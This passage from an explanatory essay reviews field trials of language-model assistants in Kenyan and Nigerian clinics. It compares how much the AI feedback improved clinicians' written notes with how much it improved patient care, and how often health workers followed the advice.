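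Experts also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the AI (interval 1.28 to 2.36), and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). So clinicians' recorded decisions improved without a clear improvement in patients' health. Both can be true because only about 2% of treatments failed, so most clinical errors cannot have led to a failure within two weeks. An individual warning could still matter a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician who credited the AI with catching a child's condition that she "would have missed on any other day", and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

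But the trial also found no clear difference in some more specific measures of care, namely whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. There may have been too few relevant patients to show a difference, or the AI may have improved the notes more than the care.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated the same patients. For 491 patients, the physician later compared the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who had not met the patients also reviewed some of the notes.

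The academic physicians preferred the assisted plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also showed no significant rise in the detection of malaria, anaemia or urinary infections. This shows that people who judge only the notes can see an improvement that someone who has examined the patient does not. The Penda ratings could still be right, since the health workers, prompts and patients were different.

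Clinicians in the two countries also handled the advice differently. In the Kenyan trial, experts rated 92% of the advice in 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's, so they filtered out little of the unhelpful advice. In contrast, the contractors who reviewed code with CriticGPT removed some of its false alarms.

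The results may differ from those in the laboratory partly because the evidence needed to find an error was missing. A reviewer of a short program or a summary usually has everything needed to spot the flaw, and so does the AI. In a clinic, the AI has only what the health worker asked about and wrote down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.
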